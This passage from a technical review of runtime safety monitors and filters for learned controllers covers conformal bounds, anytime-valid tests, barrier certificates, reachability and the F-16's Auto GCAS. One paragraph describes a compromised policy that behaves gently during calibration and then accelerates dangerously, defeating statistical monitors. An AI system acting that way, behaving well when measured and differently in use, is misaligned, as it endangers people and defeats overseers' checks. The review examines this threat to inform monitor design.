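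More runs reduce this variation. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points with 99 runs and 0.7 with 999. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 runs are enough for most purposes. The engineer can also choose a higher rank. With the 98th smallest of 99 values instead of the 95th, the engineer can be 96% sure that the bound holds in at least 95% of new drives.

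The 95% is also an average over situations. If one drive in 25 involves a parked lorry, the policy could exceed the bound on every such drive and the guarantee would still hold. Lindemann and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee the same probability in every individual situation without further assumptions. The engineer can calibrate separately for lorries, but then needs enough runs that include them.

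Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) apply the method to a predicted safety margin in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. They train a neural network to predict the rest of a run from its beginning, then measure on separate calibration runs how far the predicted margin exceeds the true one. The monitor declares a run safe if its predicted margin is greater than C, the 95% bound on this error.

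Lindemann and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict if a simulated F-16 would drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training and 5,680 for calibration. The error stayed within the bound in 96 of 100 test runs, and no run that the monitor classified as safe broke the altitude limit. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers for a simulated car, with 200 calibration runs each. For the main safety requirement, the error stayed within the bound in 95 of 100 runs for both controllers, but in one run that the monitor had classified as safe, the car later strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

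This method guarantees that at most 5% of all runs are declared safe and then turn out unsafe. This is weaker than guaranteeing that a run has a 95% chance of being safe once the monitor declares it safe. If the monitor declared only one run in ten safe, half of those could turn out unsafe and the guarantee would still hold.

Lindemann and colleagues also tried bounding the predicted state at each future time step, which shows an operator when and how a run may go wrong. For the bounds to hold at all 200 steps at once with 95% probability, they divided the allowed 5% failure probability equally among the steps. That left 0.025% for each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had enough runs for the aircraft but not for the car, because the car's simulator ran only in real time.

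*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies conformal prediction to human test pilots. Apart from the input limits, data are the only source of information about how these pilots behave.

### Testing the bound during the drive

A conformal bound relies on the policy's behaviour staying the same, and a sequential test can check this while the car is driving. Suppose we want to test the claim that the policy has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 1 m/s² at the next check, whatever has happened so far. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 4.8 after each exceedance and by 0.8 after each check without one.

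If the probability of an exceedance is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result is called Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the drive.

Three exceedances in the first ten checks raise the score to 23 and trigger the alarm, while one exceedance in twenty checks leaves the score at 0.07.

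The test is *anytime-valid*, so the monitor can read the score after every check and stop at any point. Repeated readings would raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) builds such a score for a robot that may end up closer to an obstacle than predicted.

With fixed factors, a minute of good behaviour reduces the score to about 0.0000015, and the policy would then have to exceed the bound eleven times in a row to trigger the alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by adjusting the stakes to recent behaviour.

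A barrier certificate for a system with random disturbances can be learned from data. The certificate is a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these three conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B, so a starting value of 0.02 means a risk of at most 2%. Engineers can construct B to meet the first two conditions, but a learned function may violate the third in some states, or may come to violate it if the surroundings change.

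At each step, the monitor multiplies its score by 1 + λΔB, where ΔB is the change in B. It sets λ before the step, using higher values after B has been rising and zero after B has been falling, so that a quiet period doesn't reduce the score. It also caps λ so the score can't become negative. The test needs no calibration runs and no plant model.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and permitted a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. For two valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. When they made one of these certificates invalid by adding a disturbance partway through each run, the alarm rate rose above 5% for 82% of the starting states.

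They also tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an alarm that stopped the arm, this number fell to 19. The alarm never went off in runs without a fault.

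This result came from using a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms when the certificate is valid, but it doesn't limit missed alarms when the certificate is wrong. Missed alarms matter more for safety, and the only evidence about them comes from experiments. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In the system with the added disturbance, 47% of all runs triggered an alarm and none became unsafe.

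### Using the policy's confidence to adjust a filter

Data about the policy can also adjust a safety filter without replacing its worst-case check. A filter with a control barrier function lets each step use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining safety margin. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) varies γ from 0.08 when the policy seems unreliable to 0.55 when it seems fully reliable.

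The reliability estimate comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and then tries to reconstruct it. The network is trained on the policy's observations, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

The policy learned to drive a simulated racing car on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. Borquez and Fisac tested it on three tracks with sharper corners, including right turns. In one test, the friction was 1.05, as the filter's model assumed, so the filter's guarantee applied. In the other, they lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter, so the guarantee no longer applied. They ran 60 laps in each test.

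| Filter | Completed, friction 1.05 | Lap time | Completed, friction 0.6 | Crashes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | 60 | – |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and 0.5 to 1.2 seconds faster per lap. This is a small gain, and Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

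They expect a benefit if the policy is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low, and if its confidence is also low where the filter's model is wrong. The second condition held partly by luck. The autoencoder can't detect friction, but the low friction mattered most at sharp corners, which were also unfamiliar. On a familiar track, the same loss of grip might leave the policy's confidence high and the filter permissive.

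### When new runs no longer resemble old ones

All these statistical guarantees except the false-alarm limit assume that future behaviour resembles the recordings, and retraining can suddenly break this assumption. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) lists the burden of re-verification after updates among the four main challenges in certifying automated vehicles. It may be acceptable to record 99 new drives after each update, but not 3.6 million.

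New surroundings have the same effect. A policy that accelerates gently in one city may accelerate much harder on the motorway slip roads of another. Lindemann and colleagues give the gap between simulation and reality as an example of such a change.

Even the monitor can cause a mismatch. If the engineer recorded the drives with a limits-only monitor that took over at 65.6 metres, the recordings contain no examples of the policy driving 60 metres from a wall at that speed, where the new bound would leave it in control. The engineer has to collect these examples on a test track or in a simulator, and then assume that the policy behaves the same way on the road.

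An attacker is the hardest case because they choose the policy's behaviour. A compromised policy can drive gently through every calibration run, then open the throttle fully at 57.3 metres from a real wall. The sequential test would not help, since a single exceedance is enough to cause the crash but multiplies the score by only 4.8.

One reply is to keep recalibrating the bound, as in adaptive conformal inference, where the monitor raises it after each exceedance and lowers it slightly after each check without one. In the long run, the exceedance rate approaches the chosen level even if the policy's behaviour keeps changing. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies this method to runtime assurance. Cao and colleagues object that such methods give only average or long-run guarantees. A car could have most of its exceedances in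 the first hour after an update and still meet the long-run rate.

Another reply is to allow for a limited change in advance. Suppose the new surroundings change the probability of any event by at most three percentage points. The 98th smallest of the 99 values holds with 98% probability under the old conditions, so it holds with at least 95% probability under the new ones. If the possible change is five points or more, no number of recordings can guarantee 95% in this way. The engineer also has to justify the limit on the change, which is difficult for new surroundings and hopeless when an attacker causes the change.

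The most convincing reply is to use the data only inside a hard worst-case limit. Borquez and Fisac do this, because the filter's guarantee holds for every value of γ they use, as long as the filter's model is correct. A car could likewise use recordings to decide when to start slowing gently, while the limits-only monitor still takes over at 65.6 metres. A wrong estimate would then make the trip slower or less comfortable, but keeping the hard limit would also mean losing the 8.3 metres that the recordings seemed to save.

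A filter that reads the next command can save those metres without statistics, because it needs the same 57.3 metres when the policy proposes +1 m/s². Replacing the hard limit with a statistical one therefore makes most sense when the monitor can't inspect each command and the operator can accept an occasional failure.

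## How much performance the worst-case assumption costs

At 20 m/s, with one second between checks, the limits-only monitor takes control 65.6 metres from the wall, although the car could stop in 33.3. The worst-case assumption accounts for only about 12 of the extra 32 metres, because the monitor would still need the other 20 if the policy were known to coast. With ten checks a second, the limits-only monitor would need only three extra metres.

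Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that a monitor can be perfectly safe by never letting the policy drive. It is harder to keep the system safe while leaving the policy in control for as long as possible, and a monitor can fail at this for several reasons.

### Four causes of early overrides

- **Ignorance of the policy.** The monitor allows for full throttle when the policy would in fact have coasted or braked.
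- **A long check interval.** The monitor has to act early because its next chance comes late.
- **A weak backup.** The backup can't rescue the car from some states that a better controller could handle.
- **Loose set computation.** The backup could rescue the car, but the software fails to prove it.

The braking formula shows how each of these depends on δ, and the table gives the extra gap each one requires at 20 m/s. In the first two rows, the policy would in fact coast. The third row compares a backup that brakes at 4 m/s², perhaps for comfort, with one that brakes at 6 m/s². In the last row, the software places the edge of the recoverable set five metres too far from the wall.

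| Cause | δ = 1 s | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that the policy will coast | 12.3 m | 1.0 m | 0.1 m |
| Coasting until the next check | 20.0 m | 2.0 m | 0.2 m |
| Backup brakes at 4 instead of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 17.2 m | 16.7 m |
| Recoverable set computed too small | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |

For short intervals, not knowing the policy adds roughly vδ(A − a)/b to the distance needed, where a is the acceleration that the policy would really have chosen. This extra distance shrinks in proportion to δ, because the policy can change the speed only a little in a short time. The extra distance due to the weak backup approaches 16.7 metres, the difference between the two stopping distances, and checking more often can't reduce it below that.

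Errors from loose computation shrink with δ if they are in the prediction of where the car could be at the next check, but not if they are in the recoverable set.

An engineer can reduce the performance lost to a weak backup controller by improving the backup or by verifying the policy itself. Making the safety checks faster doesn't remove the need to choose between these two options.

Measuring these performance losses in experiments is harder because researchers use different metrics. Hobbs and colleagues suggest four: how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the commands, whether it acts only near the boundary, and how large the safe set is. None of these measures task performance. For example, a racing car whose backup often takes control can still finish quickly if the backup drives well.

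### Ellipses and online prediction

Early Simplex designs used Lyapunov theory to find the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues give an example that shows how much this can leave out. A weight on a spring has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and both must stay between −1 and 1. Under the backup, the position changes at the rate x₂ and the velocity at the rate −x₁ − x₂. The function

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

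then falls along every path. A weight that starts inside the ellipse V ≤ 1 therefore stays inside it, and the ellipse fits within the square of permitted states.

If the weight starts at rest at x₁ = 1, V is 1.2, so the monitor classifies the state as unrecoverable, but the weight actually swings back safely, with a top speed of 0.55 and an overshoot to −0.16. Enlarging the ellipse would not change this, because the largest one of this shape that fits in the square is V ≤ 1.09.

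Engineers used linear matrix inequalities, conditions that computers can solve efficiently, to find a good shape for the ellipse, but it was still an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when the system had more than two state variables. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that checking whether a state lies inside such a set takes very little computation, but that the sets are conservative for nonlinear systems.

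Online prediction can identify some of the recoverable states that the ellipse misses. When the monitor simulates the backup from x₁ = 1, the simulated weight enters the ellipse after about 0.6 time units without leaving the square, which proves that the starting state is recoverable. For a system with uncertainty, the monitor has to compute a reachable set instead of a single path.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combined offline analysis with reachability calculations during operation. They tested this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor of limited strength has to balance upright. The usable region of attraction, the states from which the system can still return to balance, was 227% larger than with the earlier approach, or 3.27 times the size if taken literally. The 2016 journal version of the same title gives the less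 precise figure of over twice as large.

This gain came from better computation and would be available for any policy, because a region of attraction depends only on the plant and the backup controller. A comparison with an early Simplex monitor can therefore greatly overstate the performance lost to the worst-case assumption.

Computing sets during operation takes time, which can lengthen δ. The journal version reports running the method on small embedded processors, including Atmel AVR microcontrollers. Jäger and colleagues moved most of the computation offline, where it took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup controller. The monitor then took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and never more than 4.2 milliseconds, in a control period of 50 milliseconds.

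### Adding a second backup

Jäger and colleagues also measured how much a better choice of backup helps. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of a planned path on a pavement. They prepared two versions of a path-following backup. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually returned to the path sooner.

In each simulated run, the policy turned the wrong way for three seconds. With only the faster backup, the monitor took over when the robot was on average 0.392 metres from the path. With both backups, it took over at an average of 0.439 metres, 12% further out. The robot stayed within one metre of the path in all 1,000 runs of each version. The monitor read the policy's command in both versions, so the later takeover was due to the second backup.

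In simulation, which used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting one control period of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to prevent violations. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray up to 11 metres from the path. Predicting half a second ahead prevented most violations, but only a horizon of 0.75 seconds prevented them in every configuration. The largest deviation was then below 0.69 metres, which left about a third of the permitted margin unused.

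Fast checks reduce the performance lost by not knowing the policy, but an engineer needs a good plant model to get that benefit. If an inaccurate model forced the road car to look 0.75 seconds ahead, not knowing that the policy would coast would add 8.8 metres to the car's safety margin. With an accurate model and a 0.05-second interval between checks, it would add 0.5 metres.

The performance loss also depends on how the policy usually behaves. Jäger and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate human driving and ran it three times on an urban test track. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, excluding the start and end, where jumps in the planned path triggered the backup. A policy that stays near the middle of its path rarely reaches the boundary, even a cautiously drawn one.

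### Learned controllers on a model race track

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested a monitor on the F1/10, a racing car at one-tenth scale. Four learned controllers took turns steering, while a separate controller kept the speed constant:

- a camera network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained to imitate a path-following controller;
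- a small network trained in the same way, but using nine laser distance readings;
- a network of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to complete laps quickly;
- a linear controller, also trained by reinforcement learning.

Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor computed all the positions the car could reach in the next second if it held the current command. If this set touched a wall or a traffic cone, a backup controller that steers towards gaps took over. The learned controller regained control only after proposing safe commands for 25 periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds.

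The simulated tests consisted of 1,440 runs of up to a minute each. Those with obstacles had six cones in random places. The real car drove 80 runs without cones. The table shows the average share of time each learned controller kept control.

| Controller | Simulated, cones, 1 m/s | Simulated, no cones, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, no cones, 1 m/s | Simulated, no cones, 1.5 m/s | Real car, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
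| Camera network | 54% | 94% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| Laser network, imitation | 61% | 99% | 95% | 44% | 14% |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 13% | 50% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Linear controller | 46% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 24% |

The real-car column uses the runs in which the monitor had 25 milliseconds for each calculation, as in the standard setting.

These figures reflect more than the effect of not knowing the policy. Some overrides were probably necessary. The third controller, for example, took corners aggressively, and none of the four had encountered cones during training. The release rule also inflated the backup's share, because one 50-millisecond false alarm gave the backup control for more than a second.

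The real track was also a problem because most of it was less than a metre wide, while the simulated one was at least two metres. At 1 m/s, a car that holds its steering for a second travels a metre, and on a narrow curve it will often hit a wall. The real controller would have corrected its steering twenty times in that second. Musau and colleagues themselves call the fixed-command assumption quite conservative.

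With a verified recoverable set, a monitor would need the worst-case assumption only until the next check, plus any delay. At 1 m/s, the car travels only 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

The monitor was also too permissive in some cases. It never checked that the backup could avoid a crash, so even overriding the controller most of the time did not guarantee safety. The simulated car collided in 93 of the 1,440 runs. More than half of these collisions happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation controllers, and a longer prediction horizon eliminated them in later tests. The real car had no collisions.

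### A drone in a narrowing canyon

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small quadrotor, whose neural network controller was still learning, in a laboratory canyon that gradually narrowed. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed the flight, most strongly at the narrow end.

For each proposed command, the monitor computed where the drone could go under all the disturbances it allowed for. It accepted the command only if the drone would avoid the walls and could still return to its current state. Otherwise a conventional controller took over, and the network skipped that training step.

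Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared two ways of bounding the disturbances, making five flights with each. One used fixed worst-case bounds. The other used learned bounds, which allowed for three standard deviations either side of the mean, with both values predicted from recent measurements. In the canyon, the monitor accepted an average of 25% of the network's commands under the fixed bounds and 63% under the learned ones.

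The large improvement came from assuming a calmer environment. The monitor read the proposed command in both versions and had no more information about the network in the second. The learned bounds also offer weaker protection. Even if the disturbances followed the assumed bell curve exactly, on each axis one would fall outside the bounds about every 370 steps, or every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps per second. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say the method does not natively handle a sudden push from a person.

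The paper does not test whether the extra freedom produced a better controller and leaves that to future work. More accepted commands gave the network more training data, but the drone followed the same slow path in both versions.

### What a policy can learn inside a filter

A policy that learns while a filter is active can adapt to the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such a policy loses no performance in the long run.

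Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the system out of the viability kernel and leaves every other action unchanged. The policy trains with the filter in place and receives the reward for the action that the system actually carries out.

If the policy's expected reward inside the filter is within ε of the best possible, the theorem guarantees that the policy and filter together perform within ε of the best safe policy.

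The filter makes any policy safe, so no policy learned with it can earn more reward than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them, and the policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. The maximum reward with the filter therefore equals the maximum reward among safe policies.

Apart from some technical requirements, the theorem depends on these conditions:

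- a perfect filter exists and its rule never changes;
- every training run starts in the viability kernel;
- the system's dynamics and rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- the training method would also converge without a filter;
- the same filter remains active after training.

A monitor that knows only a policy's output limits also overrides policies that would brake in time, so it isn't a perfect filter. If its rule depends only on the current state, a similar argument gives the weaker result that a suitable training method approaches the best behaviour the monitor permits.

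The loss in performance depends on the task. A policy that has to park one metre from a wall can't do so, however long it trains, if the monitor takes over at 2.25 metres. The same monitor doesn't reduce performance when the policy's best route never goes near an obstacle.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal among four pillars, and driving quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They compared two filters with two training methods that used no filter. One filter looked up a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, as in model predictive shielding.

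The simulating filter prevented every violation during training in both tasks, across five repetitions. The other filter made mistakes but led to fewer violations than either unfiltered method. The filtered policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned significantly more reward than the others and learned faster, probably because it spent less time on actions that would have ended in a crash.

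These filters were approximations, so the results support the theorem's practical conclusion but don't test its exact conditions. The theorem also sets no limit on how long training takes.

Oh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so control switched back and forth. Suppose, in the car example, that the policy's target speed is always 10 m/s, and the monitor checks once a second and returns control as soon as its test passes. The monitor brakes at a gap of 25 metres. One second later the car is moving at 4 m/s and the test passes, so the policy accelerates again. The speeds at successive checks are 10, 4, 7, 1, 4 and 0 m/s, which is safe but would make for a very uncomfortable ride.

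The theorem doesn't rule out such proposals. If a policy proposes full throttle and the filter replaces it with exactly the right braking, the policy still earns the full reward, so training doesn't discourage the proposal. A policy can therefore perform excellently even if the filter overrides it often. But the policy may then depend on the filter for part of the driving, and a developer who later changes the filter can no longer rely on the theorem.

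The disagreement is mostly about how engineers train the policy. They have good reason to expect little performance loss if they train the policy with the filter it will use, but much less reason if they add the filter after training. Some methods penalise the policy each time the filter overrides it. This can reduce unsafe proposals, but Hadjiloizou and colleagues warn that it can also discourage useful exploration when combined with overly cautious assumptions.

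### A fighter pilot as the unknown policy

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies these ideas to a human pilot. It uses the aircraft's state and a terrain map to project the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It does not try to predict the pilot's next move. If the recovery path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

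Auto GCAS's designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. For example, the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and a pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. These exceptions leave some gaps in protection that the strict override rule would not allow.

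The designers wanted the system to act only after an attentive pilot would already have done so. They measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system starts a recovery with less time left than this, they don't count it as a nuisance.

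Data about the policy plays a modest role here. The pilots' behaviour helped to define an acceptable moment for taking over, while the projected recovery determines whether the aircraft can still escape. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers but gives less protection.

A system with several manoeuvres to choose from can wait longer before intervening, because its monitor needs to act only when the last workable one is about to fail. The delivery robot's monitor could wait longer with two backups for the same reason. The F-16 version of the system has only one manoeuvre, but experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more.

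Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main combat organisation, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure during 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software and it had made four saves. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

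The potential benefit of Auto GCAS is large. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents.

These sources don't report how often Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily in service, so they don't allow a comparison of saves with false alarms. Still, Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can treat the control policy as unknown and leave it in control until very late, if the monitor has fast checks, a strong backup and a good map.

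### False alarms when the monitor can only warn

An unnecessary override wastes some time or spoils a manoeuvre, but the next override will work just as well. A false warning also makes the next warning less effective, because the person receiving it may stop reacting. Suppose a monitor gives one false warning every ten hours and a real danger arises once every thousand hours. Only about one warning in a hundred is real. If a driver comes to ignore half the warnings, the monitor loses half its value even if it detects every danger.

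Warnings also have to come earlier. With a tenth of a second between checks, the limits-only monitor can brake at a gap of 36.4 metres when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. If it relies on a driver who takes another 1.5 seconds to react, it must warn at 87.1 metres. The policy is still in control while the driver reacts, so the reaction time counts as part of δ.

Not knowing the policy then greatly reduces performance again. If the policy were known to coast for those 1.6 seconds, the monitor could warn 21.8 metres later, at 65.3 metres. An overriding monitor with the same check interval would gain only one metre from this knowledge. Faster checks can't remove the difference, because they don't make the driver react any faster. Studying the policy is therefore much more worthwhile for a monitor that can only warn.

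Auto GCAS lies between the two, because it acts by itself but pilots can switch it off after too many false alarms.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments changed only the information the monitor had about the policy. Bak and colleagues changed how they computed the recoverable set, Jäger and colleagues changed the backups, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues changed the disturbance bounds. Musau and colleagues changed the controller, the speed and the obstacles, but always gave the monitor the same kind of information.

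A fair test would compare several monitors with the same plant, backup, recoverable set and value of δ. The first would use only the input limits, the second would also use the next command, and a third would use verified bounds on the policy's behaviour. In the wall example at 50 metres, such bounds reduced the required gap to 46.7 metres. Each monitor would supervise the same finished policy, and also a policy trained with that monitor in place, because a policy that adapts to its monitor could avoid much of the performance loss.

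Researchers should record the time each task takes as well as the number of overrides. To find out which overrides were necessary, they can return a simulator to the moment of each one, leave the policy in control and see whether a crash follows. A shorter distance to an obstacle doesn't by itself mean worse performance. The four simulated F-16s, for example, flew closer together but avoided long detours.

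Repeating the test with shorter check intervals would then show who is right. If the monitors perform differently at one second but almost the same at a tenth of a second, engineers can usually rely on the input limits and work on faster checks. If the monitor with verified bounds still does better at the shortest interval, the researchers should try a stronger backup. If that closes the gap, the original backup was the problem; otherwise, knowing the policy provides a benefit that better engineering of the monitor can't easily replace.

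The test also needs to run on a real machine, because the delivery robot had to look 15 times further ahead than predicted in simulation. It would then have to be repeated in traffic, where the gap also depends on what another driver does.

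## Whether the limits hold and what enforces them

A limits-only monitor relies on the input limits, the plant model, the sensors and the switch that hands control to the backup, though not on the policy itself. The delivery robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path while using a setting that had prevented every violation in simulation. An error in anything the monitor relies on can cause a similar failure, and the size of the failure depends on which number is wrong and in which direction.

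### A wet road

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s and the monitor checks it ten times a second. The monitor's calculation uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², so it leaves the policy in control at a gap of 36.4 metres. But rain has reduced the braking to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the policy holds full throttle until the next check. The backup then takes over at 20.3 m/s, 34.4 metres from the wall, and needs 68.7 metres to stop. The car hits the wall at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

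The policy did little to cause this crash, because the car would still have hit the wall at 13.5 m/s if the policy had braked as hard as it could from 36.4 metres.

| Actual braking | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Impact speed if accepted at 36.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36.4 m | no impact |
| 5 m/s² | 43.2 m | 8.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 53.5 m | 11.7 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 70.7 m | 14.3 m/s |

Small errors matter because the braking formula leaves no spare distance. Even at 5.9 m/s², the car reaches the wall at about 2.5 m/s.

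Checking more often reduces the effect of an error in the engine limit, because that error matters only until the backup takes over. Suppose the engine can deliver +5 m/s² but the monitor's limit is +3. With ten checks a second, the car hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. With one check a second, the last one passed at 65.6 metres from the wall, it hits at 10.4 m/s. Checking more often doesn't help with an error in the braking limit, which lasts for the whole stop.

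The engineer should therefore overestimate what the policy can do and underestimate what the backup can do. Errors in those directions only make the monitor override the policy earlier than necessary. The same brakes may need two different estimates. If they deliver between 3 and 8 m/s², depending on the road, the monitor should assume 3 m/s² for the backup. But if hard braking could itself cause harm, for example to standing passengers on a bus, the monitor should assume the policy can brake at 8 m/s².

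### Where a limit comes from

Some limits come from physics. On a level road, a tyre with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can't accelerate or slow the car by more than about 5.9 m/s², whatever the software commands. Physics is a good source of the maximum values the monitor needs for the policy. For the backup, the monitor needs a minimum braking rate, and no law of physics guarantees that brakes will deliver at least 6 m/s².

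Physical limits also depend on the surroundings. A 5% downhill slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration and reduces the braking by the same amount, which raises the gap needed at 20 m/s from 36.4 to 39.7 metres.

A trusted clamp can set a lower maximum than physics does. With one check a second, a clamp that cuts every command above +1 m/s² down to that value saves 8.3 metres. This is the same saving as recordings of gentle driving give, without assuming the policy will keep driving gently. The vehicle accelerates more slowly, although the clamp could apply only near obstacles. The clamp has to be as trustworthy as the monitor. Because it limits the command rather than the motion, it can't correct for a hill or a throttle that sticks open.

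Limits known only from observing the policy in use are the weakest kind, because an attacker or a software update can change the policy's behavior at any time.

### Delay, load and wear

Brakes take time to reach full force. Suppose the car's acceleration can change by at most 12 m/s² per second. Going from +3 to −6 m/s² then takes 0.75 seconds, during which the car travels 15 metres and loses only about 1 m/s. The gap needed at 20 m/s rises from 36.4 to 47.9 metres. If the monitor leaves out this rate limit and treats a gap of 36.4 metres as safe, the impact speed is 11.7 m/s, about the same as with brakes that deliver only 4 m/s².

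*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of control methods, recommends that a safety certificate for a system with limited actuators specify their magnitude and rate limits, how long they may stay at those limits, and whether the guarantee applies to the command the controller computes or the input the machine receives. For the car, the 0.75 seconds measure the difference between the command and the input.

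Load and wear change the limits more slowly. If the brakes deliver a fixed force, a load that adds 20% to the car's mass reduces the braking from 6 to 5 m/s². A limit measured on a new, empty car may therefore be false a year later.

### Checking that the model still matches the machine

Engineers can update a safety filter when they know that the machine has changed. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links the filter's assumptions about mass, braking force and engine force to the other engineering models of the same machine. When someone changes a value in one of those models, the software detects the contradiction and updates the filter.

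The filter was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The filter kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, computed from a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. The tests then varied the braking force between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6, running five learned policies for 100 attempts at each setting.

With the outdated filter, the vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. At a braking force of 0.5, for example, the true braking distance was four times what the filter assumed. Updating the filter without changing the policies eliminated collisions at every setting. The updated filter intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Stronger brakes helped the vehicle reach its goal more often. Retraining the policies made little further difference at most settings.

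This supports the claim that safety can be independent of the policy, as long as someone keeps the filter's parameters up to date. The simulator supplied exact values for mass and braking force, but outside a simulator, someone has to update the model for changes such as a wet road.

A filter can also estimate where its model is unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026), several neural networks learn the plant model from the same data. Where they disagree, they probably had too little data. The filter accepts only plans that stay where this disagreement is small compared with the random noise the networks predict. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that, in tests, a simplified version made exploration substantially safer than earlier filters based on neural networks did.

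The proof assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the filter classifies its predictions as certain. That assumption can fail on a wet road. If all the training data come from dry roads and the networks have no input that indicates rain, their predictions will agree but all be wrong.

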